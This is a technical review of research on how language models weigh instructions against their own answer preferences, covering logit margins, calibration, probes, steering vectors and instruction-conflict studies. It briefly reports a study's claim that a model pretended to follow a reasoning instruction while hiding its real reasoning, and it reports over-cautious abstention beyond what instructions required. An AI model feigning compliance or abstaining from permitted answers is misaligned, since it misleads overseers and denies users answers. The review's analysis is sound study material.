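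With closed models, researchers depend on what the developer's interface returns. In their four-phase abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues could read log-probabilities from GPT-4o. With DeepSeek, which they accessed through a hosted service, they had to sample at a temperature of 0.7 because greedy decoding returned no log-probabilities. An interface that lists only the most likely tokens may also omit A when the model is most likely to answer B.

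A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for its output probabilities. In *TASR* (2026), a study of when a model should stop retrieving documents, 96.5% of stated confidence ratings were the same number, while the logit margin ranged from about 0 to 14.9. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the logits. Telling models to report the confidence reflected in their output probabilities made no significant difference.

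### From logits to calibrated confidence

The method of calibrating confidence by dividing the logits by a constant, here written τ, is called temperature scaling:

p = softmax(z/τ)

The best τ gives the smallest expected calibration error. To compute this error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

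With τ = 2, the margins +3, +1 and −1 become +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5, and the probabilities of B become 0.82, 0.62 and 0.38. Greedy decoding still gives B, B and A. The push and the preference both shrink by half, so w doesn't change. This makes w easier to compare between models than a, which depends on each model's logit scale.

Calibration needs to be done on questions without an instruction to give a particular answer. Once the prompt contains "answer B", a probability of 0.82 for B no longer means that B is right about 82% of the time, because most of that probability may come from the instruction.

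An instruction might also make the model less decisive in general, halving the gap between every pair of options. This would give w = 0.5 and count as partial gating, even though the instruction hadn't acted on A in particular. Measuring the gap between two options that the instruction doesn't mention, such as C and D, would test for this. If that gap also halves, the instruction has flattened the whole distribution.

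### Whether logit differences track evidence

Using d to measure confidence assumes that d reflects evidence about the question. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three visual tasks. Models judged which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. Each image favoured one answer by a controlled amount, while irrelevant details such as the noise pattern varied. In a fourth task, models judged which of two cities had the larger population. The main model was the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with further tests on Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the closed reasoning model Gemini Flash 3.

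Their benchmark is an ideal observer who receives a noisy signal, x = Δ + ε, where Δ is the true strength of the evidence and ε is noise. The sign of x determines the choice, and its size determines how likely the choice is to be right. If the logit difference behaves like x, it should rise and fall with the evidence, and among equally hard questions a larger difference should mean a better chance of being right. A stricter prediction is that errors on easy questions should come with small logit differences, because noise can barely push x past zero when the evidence is strong.

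Qwen's results on the visual tasks matched these predictions. On the contrast task, the strength of the evidence predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The size of the logit difference had an AUROC of 0.907, and combining the two measures raised it to 0.926. As the evidence grew stronger, the logit difference rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones. This pattern appeared in every combination of model and task analysed except Gemma 3 on contrast, where the difference stayed flat on wrong answers.

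The city task is closer to recalling facts. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but among questions with similar population ratios, it was still more likely to be right when the logit difference was larger.

The results also show that answer biases can be large. Qwen chose option A in 65% of the city comparisons, and when two circles were the same size, it was predicted to answer "below" only about 12.5% of the time. On the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues swapped which letter stood for which side in half the trials, so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for evidence.

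On a harder task, questions about blurred scenes containing several objects, the logit difference still helped predict which answers were right, but it did not shrink on wrong answers as the evidence grew stronger. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because they had no model of how blur should affect an ideal observer on these questions. Even in the simple tasks, the findings do not show whether the logit difference represents the probability of being right or just the raw strength of the evidence.

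Once a reasoning model such as Gemini Flash 3 has written out its answer, the logits saturate, strongly favouring that answer however close the decision was. The researchers therefore cut off the written reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer there, which did not significantly change accuracy. Without the cut, the margin could be large and nearly constant across questions, which a fixed response would also produce.

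To see whether the signal affected behaviour, they showed Qwen its earlier answers on the contrast task and asked it to repeat each one or abstain. They told it to abstain unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being right, and that abstaining would disappoint the user. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its original answers. The logit difference predicted abstention better than the strength of the evidence did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796).

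Kumaran and colleagues call this policy near-optimal because it agreed on 91.6% of trials with a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences. The term fits how Qwen ranked its answers but not where it set the threshold, since the answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% in the instruction.

They had chosen 60% by trial and error. In preliminary experiments, more permissive prompts made the model commit to nearly every answer, and stricter prompts made it abstain on nearly every one. They mention this only in their methods, without figures, but it matters for any attempt to tell deliberation from obedience. Go back to the preferences of 3, 5 and 7, and keep w at 1:

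- An instruction that adds 1 gives margins of −2, −4 and −6, and the model never complies.
- An instruction that adds 6 gives +3, +1 and −1, and compliance depends on the preference.
- An instruction that adds 12 gives +9, +7 and +5, and the model always complies.

The preference counts in full each time, but it changes the answers only under the middle instruction. Confidence could likewise have influenced Qwen under the extreme prompts without changing its answers, or a strict enough prompt may have removed that influence. The abstention rates can't distinguish these possibilities, but the margins under those prompts would help. In either case, Qwen was instructed to consult its confidence, so the experiment doesn't test whether confidence can reduce compliance.

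### Whether pushes add up

The equation for m treats the instruction and the model's preference as quantities that add in logits. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a related claim about examples in the prompt and steering. They asked models whether they would say statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Up to 128 earlier exchanges in the prompt showed an assistant answering in character. They also added a steering vector for the persona at one layer, with varying strength. Their equation, with some letters changed to avoid a clash with the margin equation, is:

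log(p/(1 − p)) = b + k·s + γ·N^(1−α)

Here p is the probability of answering in character, b is the model's starting log-odds, s is the steering strength, and k is its effect per unit. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α sets how quickly further examples lose their effect. No term multiplies s by N, so a given steering strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains.

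The fit was close. At steering strengths held out from the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona should take over:

N* = (−(k·s + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

These predictions correlated with the actual crossover points at 0.97 in Llama 8B, 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified network. In that network, steering shifts the logits in proportion to its strength, which multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

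Additivity fails when steering is strong. For Llama 8B, the equation held up to a steering strength of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, and much stronger steering moved the answers back toward 50-50. Bigelow and colleagues also note that the equation fits averages better than individual responses. A high correlation is easier to reach when many probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so it is not a strict test of additivity for probabilities in between.

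In this equation, the starting preference b keeps its full weight however many examples the prompt contains, as it would if w = 1. But b is a single number for a whole set of questions, so the fit can't show whether a model resists more on questions where its preference is stronger.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) did compare individual questions. The models judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, or whether a set of statements could all be true. Chen placed a soft prefix before each prompt, a short series of vectors optimised to push the model from the right answer to a chosen wrong one. He then tried to predict each question's margin with the prefix in place from its margin without it. The simplest formula adds the same shift to every margin (w = 1). A more flexible one also multiplies the original margin by a fitted constant, w, and allows different constants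 for questions with different right answers.

On new questions, the flexible formula explained 82% to 87% of the variation in margins for Gemma 4 31B, 55% to 76% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 20% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. Among the questions that the prefix was meant to flip, it explained 38% to 67% for Gemma and almost nothing for either Qwen model. On these questions, how strongly a Qwen model had favoured the right answer was of little help in predicting the final margin. This might be because w was close to 0 or because the prefix pushed much harder on some questions than others, and the quality of the fit does not distinguish between these explanations.

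The contrast among targeted questions also rests on only six logical forms, and when the data were divided in other ways, it was clear for only one of the two tasks. The preferences were probably weak too, since adding 2 to the wrong answer's score flipped 75% to 78% of Qwen3.6's targeted judgments. A prefix optimised to override the right answer may work quite differently from an ordinary request.

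### Reading an answer at each layer

The final margin doesn't show whether the network worked out A before answering B. The logit lens looks for A along the way. It takes the residual stream h after layer ℓ, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which normally turns the last layer's vector into logits:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

This gives the probabilities the model would output if it stopped at that layer. If the model weighs the instruction, support for A should rise as the network recalls the fact, and that support should still count against B at the final layer. Under gating, support for A should rise less than on the plain question, or rise and then fall. If the model answers B without working out its own answer, support for A should not rise at any layer.

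*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applied the lens to a 28-layer model instructed not to say a word it would otherwise probably say. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it failed. In the cases where it obeyed, the model had evidently begun to produce the word before the last layers suppressed it.

Confidence doesn't explain which cases succeeded. Among cases where the word was very likely, its probability without the instruction averaged 0.93 when the model later obeyed and 0.94 when it later failed. The instruction lowered these figures to 0.22 and 0.86, which are drops of roughly 3.9 and 0.9 in log-odds. Sorting the cases by outcome guarantees some difference, but the gap shows how much the effect of one instruction can vary when d hardly varies.

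The lens is least reliable in early layers. It often produces nonsense there because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the residual stream is not yet in the format that the unembedding matrix decodes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens also gives some tokens systematically too much probability until the very end of the network. In that paper, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which learns a separate linear map and offset for each layer to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output.

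This training makes the tuned lens more accurate, but it could mislead when the prompt contains an instruction. Because the lens has learned to predict the final output, it may read B from an early trace of the words "answer B", before the network's answer is determined. Early readings can also be generic. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers were mostly very common tokens, and a check suggested that this reflected what those layers contained rather than a bias from training the lens.

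The layer at which an answer settles is too weakly related to how sure the model is to be used in place of d. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to settle later, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

### Splitting the margin among components

Direct logit attribution computes how much each component of the network adds to the final margin. If c_k is the vector that component k adds to the residual stream, u_A and u_B are the rows of the unembedding matrix for A and B, and r is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream, that component contributes:

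(u_B − u_A) · c_k / r

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can be used to explain closed ones, uses the same kind of projection to score answers at each layer. According to the paper, the calculation is exact, apart from rounding, when each label is a single token, and approximate when labels are longer.

On the question where the model prefers A by 5 logits, attribution could give any of these results:

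| Process | Components that recall the fact | Components that respond to the instruction | Later components that cancel the fact | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | −5 | +6 | 0 | +1 |
| Partial gating | −2.5 | +6 | 0 | +3.5 |
| The fact never reaches the output | 0 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| The fact arrives and is cancelled | −5 | +6 | +5 | +6 |

The last two rows have the same margin and both count as a fixed response, but the network recalls A and then overrides it only in the last row. A single question would not establish this, because a component that always adds 5 toward B would look the same as one that cancels the fact. On the questions where d is 3 and 7, a cancelling component should contribute +3 and +7.

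The normalisation factor r can distort the result. If an instruction causes some component to write a large vector unrelated to either answer, r grows and every other contribution shrinks. The components that recall the fact then appear suppressed, even though their outputs are unchanged. Comparing the vectors c_k before dividing by r would show whether this has happened.

Attribution also misses indirect effects. An attention head might read "answer B" and write a signal that causes later layers to suppress A. If that signal does not directly favor either answer, attribution gives the head a score of zero and assigns the whole effect to the later layers. To find such a head, a researcher has to change its output and see whether the margin changes.

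## How an instruction is represented inside the model

When a model doesn't comply, it may have failed to register the instruction, or it may have registered it and done something else. A simple check is to give the model the same instruction with nothing opposing it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions they had written, such as to reply in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. Given only one instruction from a pair, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message contained its opposite, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of trials.

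Llama can carry out these instructions, so their difficulty doesn't explain the failures. But its behaviour doesn't show whether the overridden instruction was represented at all inside the network.

### Told to reason the wrong way

Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance versus Sensibility*, looked for such a trace by telling models to use a type of reasoning that did not suit the task. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. The tasks were logic puzzles (deduction), number sequences to continue (induction), stories with a missing middle (abduction) and factual claims to check, which human annotators had labelled individually. They paired every task with instructions to use each of the three types. The eight models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and six with open weights. A language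 model then judged which type of reasoning each response had used, and it agreed with human annotators almost 90% of the time.

In 43.5% of responses, the models used the type that suited the task instead of the one in the instruction. In 18.6% they used the type in the instruction instead of the suitable one, and in 5.7% they used neither. In the remaining third or so, the type in the instruction suited the task and the models used it. When the two types differed and the models used one of them, they used the suitable one about 70% of the time.

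Compliance ranged from 39% for OLMo3 7B to 65.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in the way that suited the task would still comply about a third of the time, so these rates overstate how much the models followed the instruction.

Some failures to follow the instruction may have occurred because it didn't fit the task, rather than because the models judged it to be a bad one. For instance, the deductive prompt told the model that it had a general rule to apply. This is false when the task is to work out the rule behind a number sequence, so it is unclear what full compliance would involve.

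The effect of complying on accuracy also varied widely between tasks. On the logic puzzles, Gemini was right 42% of the time when it followed an unsuitable instruction and 87% when it ignored one. On the stories, the figures were 90% and 87%. A model that weighs instructions against the likely loss of accuracy should comply less often on the puzzles, but Tan and colleagues give compliance rates only for all the tasks together.

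They summarise another result as a drop in confidence under conflict, though they made a different comparison. After each response, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability of "true". Here are the averages for the six open models:

| Final answer | Used the instructed reasoning | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.712 | 0.694 |
| Incorrect | 0.566 | 0.483 |

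This compares compliant responses with non-compliant ones. More than half of the compliant responses probably came from prompts where the instruction suited the task, so the gap could reflect the conflict between instruction and task, the failure to comply, or both. The model also gave this rating after answering, with the instruction still in the conversation, and may have leaned toward "false" because its response had broken the instruction. The rating is therefore a poor measure of d, the model's preference for its own answer, and can't show that doubts about the instructed method led the model to abandon it.

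The probes are more relevant to whether the model represented the instruction. Tan and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the question's tokens at each layer of the open models and trained a linear classifier on the average. The classifier identified the instructed type of reasoning almost perfectly, even when the model went on to use another type. The researchers locate the encoding of the instructed type in the middle-to-late layers. A classifier trained to predict whether the model would comply did only moderately well.

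A model can therefore encode an instruction and still not follow it. The probe's task was easy, however, because each type of reasoning had a single fixed prompt. The probe only had to distinguish which of three paragraphs came before the question, and a trace of the word "abductive" would have been enough. Tan and colleagues interpret the results as deliberate non-compliance, which goes well beyond what such a probe can establish.

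Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, showed a related problem in Qwen3-14B. Their probes identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but each type came from its own dataset, so the probes could have scored as well by recognising the dataset. When they removed everything that could be linearly predicted from the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. It had to fall, because each dataset corresponded to exactly one type of reasoning, so removing information about the dataset also removed information about the reasoning type. The result is a good reason to distrust the 100% figure, but not evidence that the model has no representation of reasoning types.

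Tan and colleagues print a response that is better evidence that an instruction registered. Llama 3.3 70B was told to reason abductively about whether Missoula is in Montana. It wrote that it was looking for the simplest and most probable hypothesis, but then deduced the answer from a premise that stated it outright. Tan and colleagues think the model was pretending to comply while hiding its real reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the instruction changed the model's vocabulary but not its inference.

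Finally, the researchers tried to increase compliance by changing the model's activations. They paired compliant and non-compliant responses to the same question, matched for the instructed type and for whether the answer was correct, and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector. Adding this vector at layers 14 to 17 of OLMo3 7B raised compliance by up to 29%. Subtracting it made the model answer without written reasoning more often. Such answers can't count as compliant, so adding the vector may have raised compliance partly by making the model write out more reasoning, rather than by making it follow the instruction more closely.

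Steering also made OLMo more likely to leave out the tags meant to enclose its answer. This was probably already a problem without steering, since OLMo scored 25% on the stories under the deductive instruction, and guessing between the two options would give 50%.

### Turning an instruction into a vector

Tan and colleagues built their vector from the difference between complying and not complying. To isolate the instruction itself, researchers usually compare the same request with and without it. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, applied this method to instructions about format, length and particular words. They ran pairs of prompts such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without a request for valid JSON, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. At a given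 layer, the instruction vector is the average difference over N pairs, scaled to length 1:

v = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i),  u = v/‖v‖

Here h_i⁺ is the residual stream with the instruction and h_i is the residual stream without it. To steer a new prompt, they added c·u at one layer and every token position. For format instructions, they chose c to move the new prompt as far along u as an average prompt that contains the instruction:

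c = z̄ − h·u

where z̄ is the average of h_i⁺·u. If prompts with the instruction average 9 in this direction and the new prompt is at 2, c is 7.

The experiments covered four models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without a format instruction in the prompt, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. Steering vectors from instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 also worked in the base versions, which lacked that training. In the 2B model, they worked better than the base version's own vectors. The base model seems to have already been able to act on much of this signal but was worse at producing it from the text of an instruction.

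Averaging over questions limits what such a vector can show about weighing. Suppose "answer B" works partly by suppressing the model's own answer, which is Paris on one question and oxygen on another. The suppression would point in a different direction for each question, so it would largely cancel out in the average. The push toward B would remain because it is common to all the questions. An instruction vector may therefore capture something like the push *a* in the margin equation but miss any gating of the model's own answer.

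For the same reason, the method failed on instructions to end with a particular sentence when that sentence varied between prompts. The vector for "do not use this word" also backfired by raising the forbidden word's probability, so Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector for including the word and subtracted that instead. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the forbidden word's probability also rose before the last layers suppressed it. An instruction not to answer A could therefore strengthen A at some layers, and a researcher who found A there might mistake it for the model's own answer.

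A vector can also depend on how the instruction is worded. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *SAIF* that a vector built from one phrasing of an instruction barely works for a paraphrase. So they wrote six versions of each instruction, including translations into Chinese and German, and looked for what the versions had in common.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Across 800 pairs of prompts, they counted how often each feature was inactive without the instruction and active with it. They kept the 15 features with the highest counts and steered the model by adding all of them, each at its average strength. They argue that a single feature is too narrow to make the model follow an instruction.

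The features they found respond to more than instructions. One in Gemma 2 2B responds to "Translate the sentence to French", but also to a note that a book was translated from Russian and to advice about changing a console's language settings. It appears to represent translation and languages as a topic. A feature like this would be active when a model obeys a request to translate, when it ignores the request, and when it processes text about someone else's translation. Its activation shows that the model has represented the topic of the instruction, but not that it has treated the text as an instruction.

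### Predicting compliance before the first word

If a model's compliance is determined before it starts writing, a probe at the end of the prompt might predict it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, trained such probes. The probes predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, on new types of instruction.

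The probes did not carry over to new types of instruction, as a general signal for "about to comply" should have. They probably detected something narrower, such as whether the model was likely to include a requested keyword. Steering along the direction they found gave small improvements, and that direction was related to how the prompt was phrased. If some phrasings make an instruction easier to follow, they would produce this result even if the model never assessed whether to follow it.

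The word "know" in the title needs care for the same reason. A probe could predict failure from a feature of the prompt that makes failure likely, even if the model doesn't use that feature to anticipate its own mistake. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) later examined whether models can estimate how well they have followed an instruction. Existing methods struggled, particularly with subtle errors. Using internal states helped somewhat but was still inadequate in more complex cases.

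### A shared sequence with different parts

Even if different instructions have different signals, the network might process them in a similar way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Weight Patching* by comparing the base and instruction-trained versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on six formatting instructions, such as to write in capital letters or to avoid commas.

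They first extracted a vector for each instruction from the trained model, using the method of Stolfo and colleagues. They then measured how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer matched that vector, a similarity written here as F. The trained model has a higher F than the base model on the same prompt. To find out which parts of the network create the difference, they copied the weights of one component from the trained model into the base model and calculated how much of the gap this closed:

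E = (F_patched − F_base)/(F_trained − F_base)

If F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the trained model, and copying one component's weights from the trained model into the base model raises F to 0.26, the copy closes 10% of the gap.

They also ran a version of activation patching, which copies a component's output instead of its weights. The two methods can give different results for an attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens. Suppose a head collects a signal from earlier layers. Its output in the trained model already contains the signal, so copying the output restores a lot. Copying its weights restores little, because the base model's earlier layers don't supply that signal.

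The two methods did pick out different components. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward parts, in early layers. Sun and colleagues then removed and restored the highest-ranked components and measured performance on the capital-letters instruction:

| Components | Effect of removing them | Effect of restoring them in the base model |
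|---|---|---|
| Early neurons | Sharp loss | Substantial recovery |
| Middle-layer heads | Sharp loss | Limited recovery |
| Late neurons | Rapid loss | Substantial recovery |

They interpret this as three stages, in which early neurons produce a signal for the instruction, middle-layer heads aggregate it and pass it on, and late neurons turn it into output. The heads are necessary but can't recreate the signal by themselves. They also attend to the text of the instruction much more in the trained model than in the base model, which fits a role in passing information along.

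Tracing backwards from the heads gave further support. For each of the 20 highest-ranked heads, Sun and colleagues identified the neurons that supplied its input and compared them with the early neurons that weight patching had found. The overlap averaged about 35% over the 20 heads and about 55% for the best-matching head.

The early neurons also seem to work as a group. No single one had much effect, but removing a fairly small set could make performance collapse abruptly. Removing late neurons had a more gradual, additive effect. Researchers who ablate early neurons one at a time could therefore mistake each of them for unimportant.

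The stages came in a similar order for all six instructions, but the components only partly overlapped. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one instruction, recovery was usually strongest on that instruction and weaker on the others. This could help explain why the probes of Heo and colleagues failed on new types of instruction. A probe trained on one set of components would detect little when another instruction relies mostly on a different set.

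Sun and colleagues chose these six instructions because the vectors for the rest of the benchmark were too weak to use, so the evidence for a common sequence may leave out instructions that work differently. Neuron rankings are also less certain in larger models. Testing every neuron in the 13B model would take about 20 days of computing time, so they mostly screened neurons with an approximation that takes 28 seconds. The approximation's top 1,000 neurons overlapped with those of the exact method by 49% in the 13B model, compared with 80% in the 3B model.

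None of these formatting instructions required a model to give an answer it thought was wrong. The experiments therefore show how an instruction comes to influence the output when little opposes it, but not where in that process a strong preference for another answer could interfere.

### When two instructions conflict

Conflicts between a system prompt and a user are closer to the case of a model whose own answer opposes an instruction, because the model can't satisfy both demands. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied these conflicts in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, a system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five. In other prompts, the user's message contained both demands, but one came from a source with more social authority, such as a chief executive rather than an intern, or a large majority rather than a minority.

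Probes reading the model's activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether it would follow the favoured side, the other side or neither, with a three-outcome AUROC above 0.89. Most of this information was available by about layer 10. The probes' directions for different social conflicts were similar, but the direction for conflicts between system and user was almost unrelated to them. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single representation of "the side with authority wins".

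Zeng then measured how much the text of each instruction contributed, through the attention heads, to the logit of the first word of the response. One instruction raised that logit and the other lowered it in 25.6% of conflicts between system and user and 16.4% of conflicts between a majority and a minority. In these opposed cases, the majority was usually the side that raised the logit (71.7%), but the system prompt rarely was (10.9%).

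These figures suggest that a system prompt can push against the output without preventing it. However, the first word is a weak indicator for many of Zeng's instructions, because a response of three sentences and one of twelve could both begin with "The". In about three quarters of the conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed in the same direction, and the model may have represented the conflict in a way that did not affect the first word.

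Zeng's attempt at steering was less successful. Zeng subtracted the average activations for conflicts with the system prompt from those for conflicts with a majority, hoping the resulting vector would make the model obey the system prompt more. The test question was about the capital of China, with one side asking for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. The answer became shorter whichever side had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction. But a vector that only shortens answers would produce the same result, and in one of the two arrangements a random vector also shortened them.

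Balp-Straffon and colleagues followed up this work with their 41 pairs of instructions. To measure how much authority the system prompt has, they compared it with a control in which both instructions were in the user's message. Gemma 4 31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B followed instructions 29 points less often when they were in the system prompt, even though developers are supposed to have more authority there.

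A probe of Llama's activations predicted with 97% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow, on a test set where each side won equally often. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, how each was worded, and which one was in the system prompt scored 80%, so the activations appear to add 17 percentage points.

Some of that gain may simply reflect the model's preference for certain instructions. A model that always prefers prose to JSON will follow the system prompt or the user, whichever asks for prose. The pair of instructions and their arrangement together predict the winner perfectly, but the comparison classifier added separate effects for each and could not use the combination. A probe could do better just by detecting the model's preference for prose, which is closer to the model's own answer than to a decision about whom to obey.

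To steer the model, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained separate probes at layer 12 for four of the pairs and averaged their directions. Adding this average to the residual stream raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, excluding garbled responses. At a lower strength, the average direction reached 39.5%, while the individual directions reached 11% to 26%. The direction that best separated the outcomes reached 15.6%, so how well a direction predicts behaviour may be a poor guide to how well it steers.

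The average direction worked in both arrangements for two pairs of instructions, bulleted or numbered lists and two opening greetings. Compliance with the system prompt's instruction ended above 65% whichever of the two it was, as one would expect if the direction strengthened the system prompt's side. For the other two pairs, JSON or prose and past or present tense, the direction worked in only one arrangement, as would happen if it pushed the model toward a particular format or tense regardless of who had asked for it.

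## Whether the model's confidence drives its choice to answer

The choice between answering and abstaining is easier to study than the choice between two instructions. Researchers can measure a model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, then check whether that confidence predicts whether it answers. Kumaran and colleagues did this in four phases with GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B.

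The researchers used 1,000 factual questions with four options each: the right answer, a similar wrong answer, a less similar one and an unrelated one. For a question about who had received an engineering award in 2010, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate". In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four. The researchers then used the calibrated confidence in the chosen option as the predictor for later phases. The option to abstain can't have influenced this confidence, because they had not yet offered it.

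### Offering a way out

In Phase 2 the models received the same questions again and could now reply "5" to abstain. The prompt told them to be very careful because some questions might have no correct answer, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. In fact, every question had a correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy in Phase 1 | Abstention in Phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstains half the time |
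|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose to 69.1%. Its probability of abstaining fell by about 12 points for each 10-point rise in its Phase 1 confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and ten measures of the question's meaning. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any of them. But two of the three were weak predictors to compare against, because the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions and the ten measures of meaning captured only 23% of the variation in the data they summarised. Confidence also left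 a lot unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction.

The 77% threshold published for GPT-4o is uncertain. The threshold is the intercept of the fitted regression divided by the size of its slope, which is 2.746/4.871, or 56%, when confidence is the only predictor. The 77% figure comes from a regression that also includes the question's difficulty, but difficulty is a weak predictor, and adding it should not move the threshold by 20 points. GPT-4o's average confidence should be close to its accuracy of 63.7%, and it abstained slightly more than half the time, so the true threshold is probably between 56% and 77%.

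### Telling the model where to draw the line

In Phase 4, the model had to rate its confidence silently and compare the rating with a threshold, T%, stated in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

Both the threshold and GPT-4o's Phase 1 confidence strongly affected abstention. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation increased the log-odds of abstaining by 1.03, while a one-standard-deviation rise in confidence reduced them by 1.09. Adding confidence to a regression that had only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

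The fitted rule also gives an indifference threshold, the value of T at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer and to abstain. With difficulty left out, it is:

T₅₀ = −97.6 + 1.80 × confidence

At 80% confidence this gives −97.6 + 144, or about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have an indifference threshold of 80%. GPT-4o is therefore far more cautious than the instruction requires. The switch from answering to abstaining is also gradual:

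P(abstain) = 1/(1 + exp(−(T − T₅₀)/31))

These are the abstention rates that the rule predicts for GPT-4o:

| Confidence | Told to abstain below 0% | Below 50% | Below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 78% | 95% |
| 80% | 18% | 53% | 85% |
| 95% | 9% | 32% | 70% |

A calibrated and perfectly obedient model would have 0% throughout the first two columns and 100% throughout the last.

Kumaran and colleagues call 1.80 the scale and take it to mean that GPT-4o gives its own confidence nearly twice the weight it gives the threshold. This may overstate the difference, because the scale depends on how they measured confidence. If the model's silent ratings run from 20% to 95% while its calibrated confidence runs only from 50% to 90%, each point of calibrated confidence corresponds to almost two points of the rating. A model that gave its rating and the threshold equal weight would then still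 show a scale near 1.8.

The scale was 0.66 for Gemma, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 1.49 for Qwen. On questions of average difficulty, DeepSeek answers much more readily than the instruction allows, with an indifference threshold of about 96% at 80% confidence. Leaving difficulty out of the rule gives a threshold of 75.7%, which looks nearly ideal, but this amounts to setting the difficulty score to zero, the score of a question that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs. Using average difficulty instead of zero changes GPT-4o's own threshold by only about 3 points.

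### Steering Gemma toward or away from an answer

These results are correlations between a model's earlier confidence and its later behaviour. Phase 3 tested for a causal effect by changing a model's activations. It used Gemma 3 27B because outside researchers can't change GPT-4o's activations.

Kumaran and colleagues built the steering vector from Gemma's activations under the Phase 2 prompt. They ranked questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, and contrasted the activations for 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, and the four option numbers were about equally common in the two groups. They then added or subtracted the vector while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

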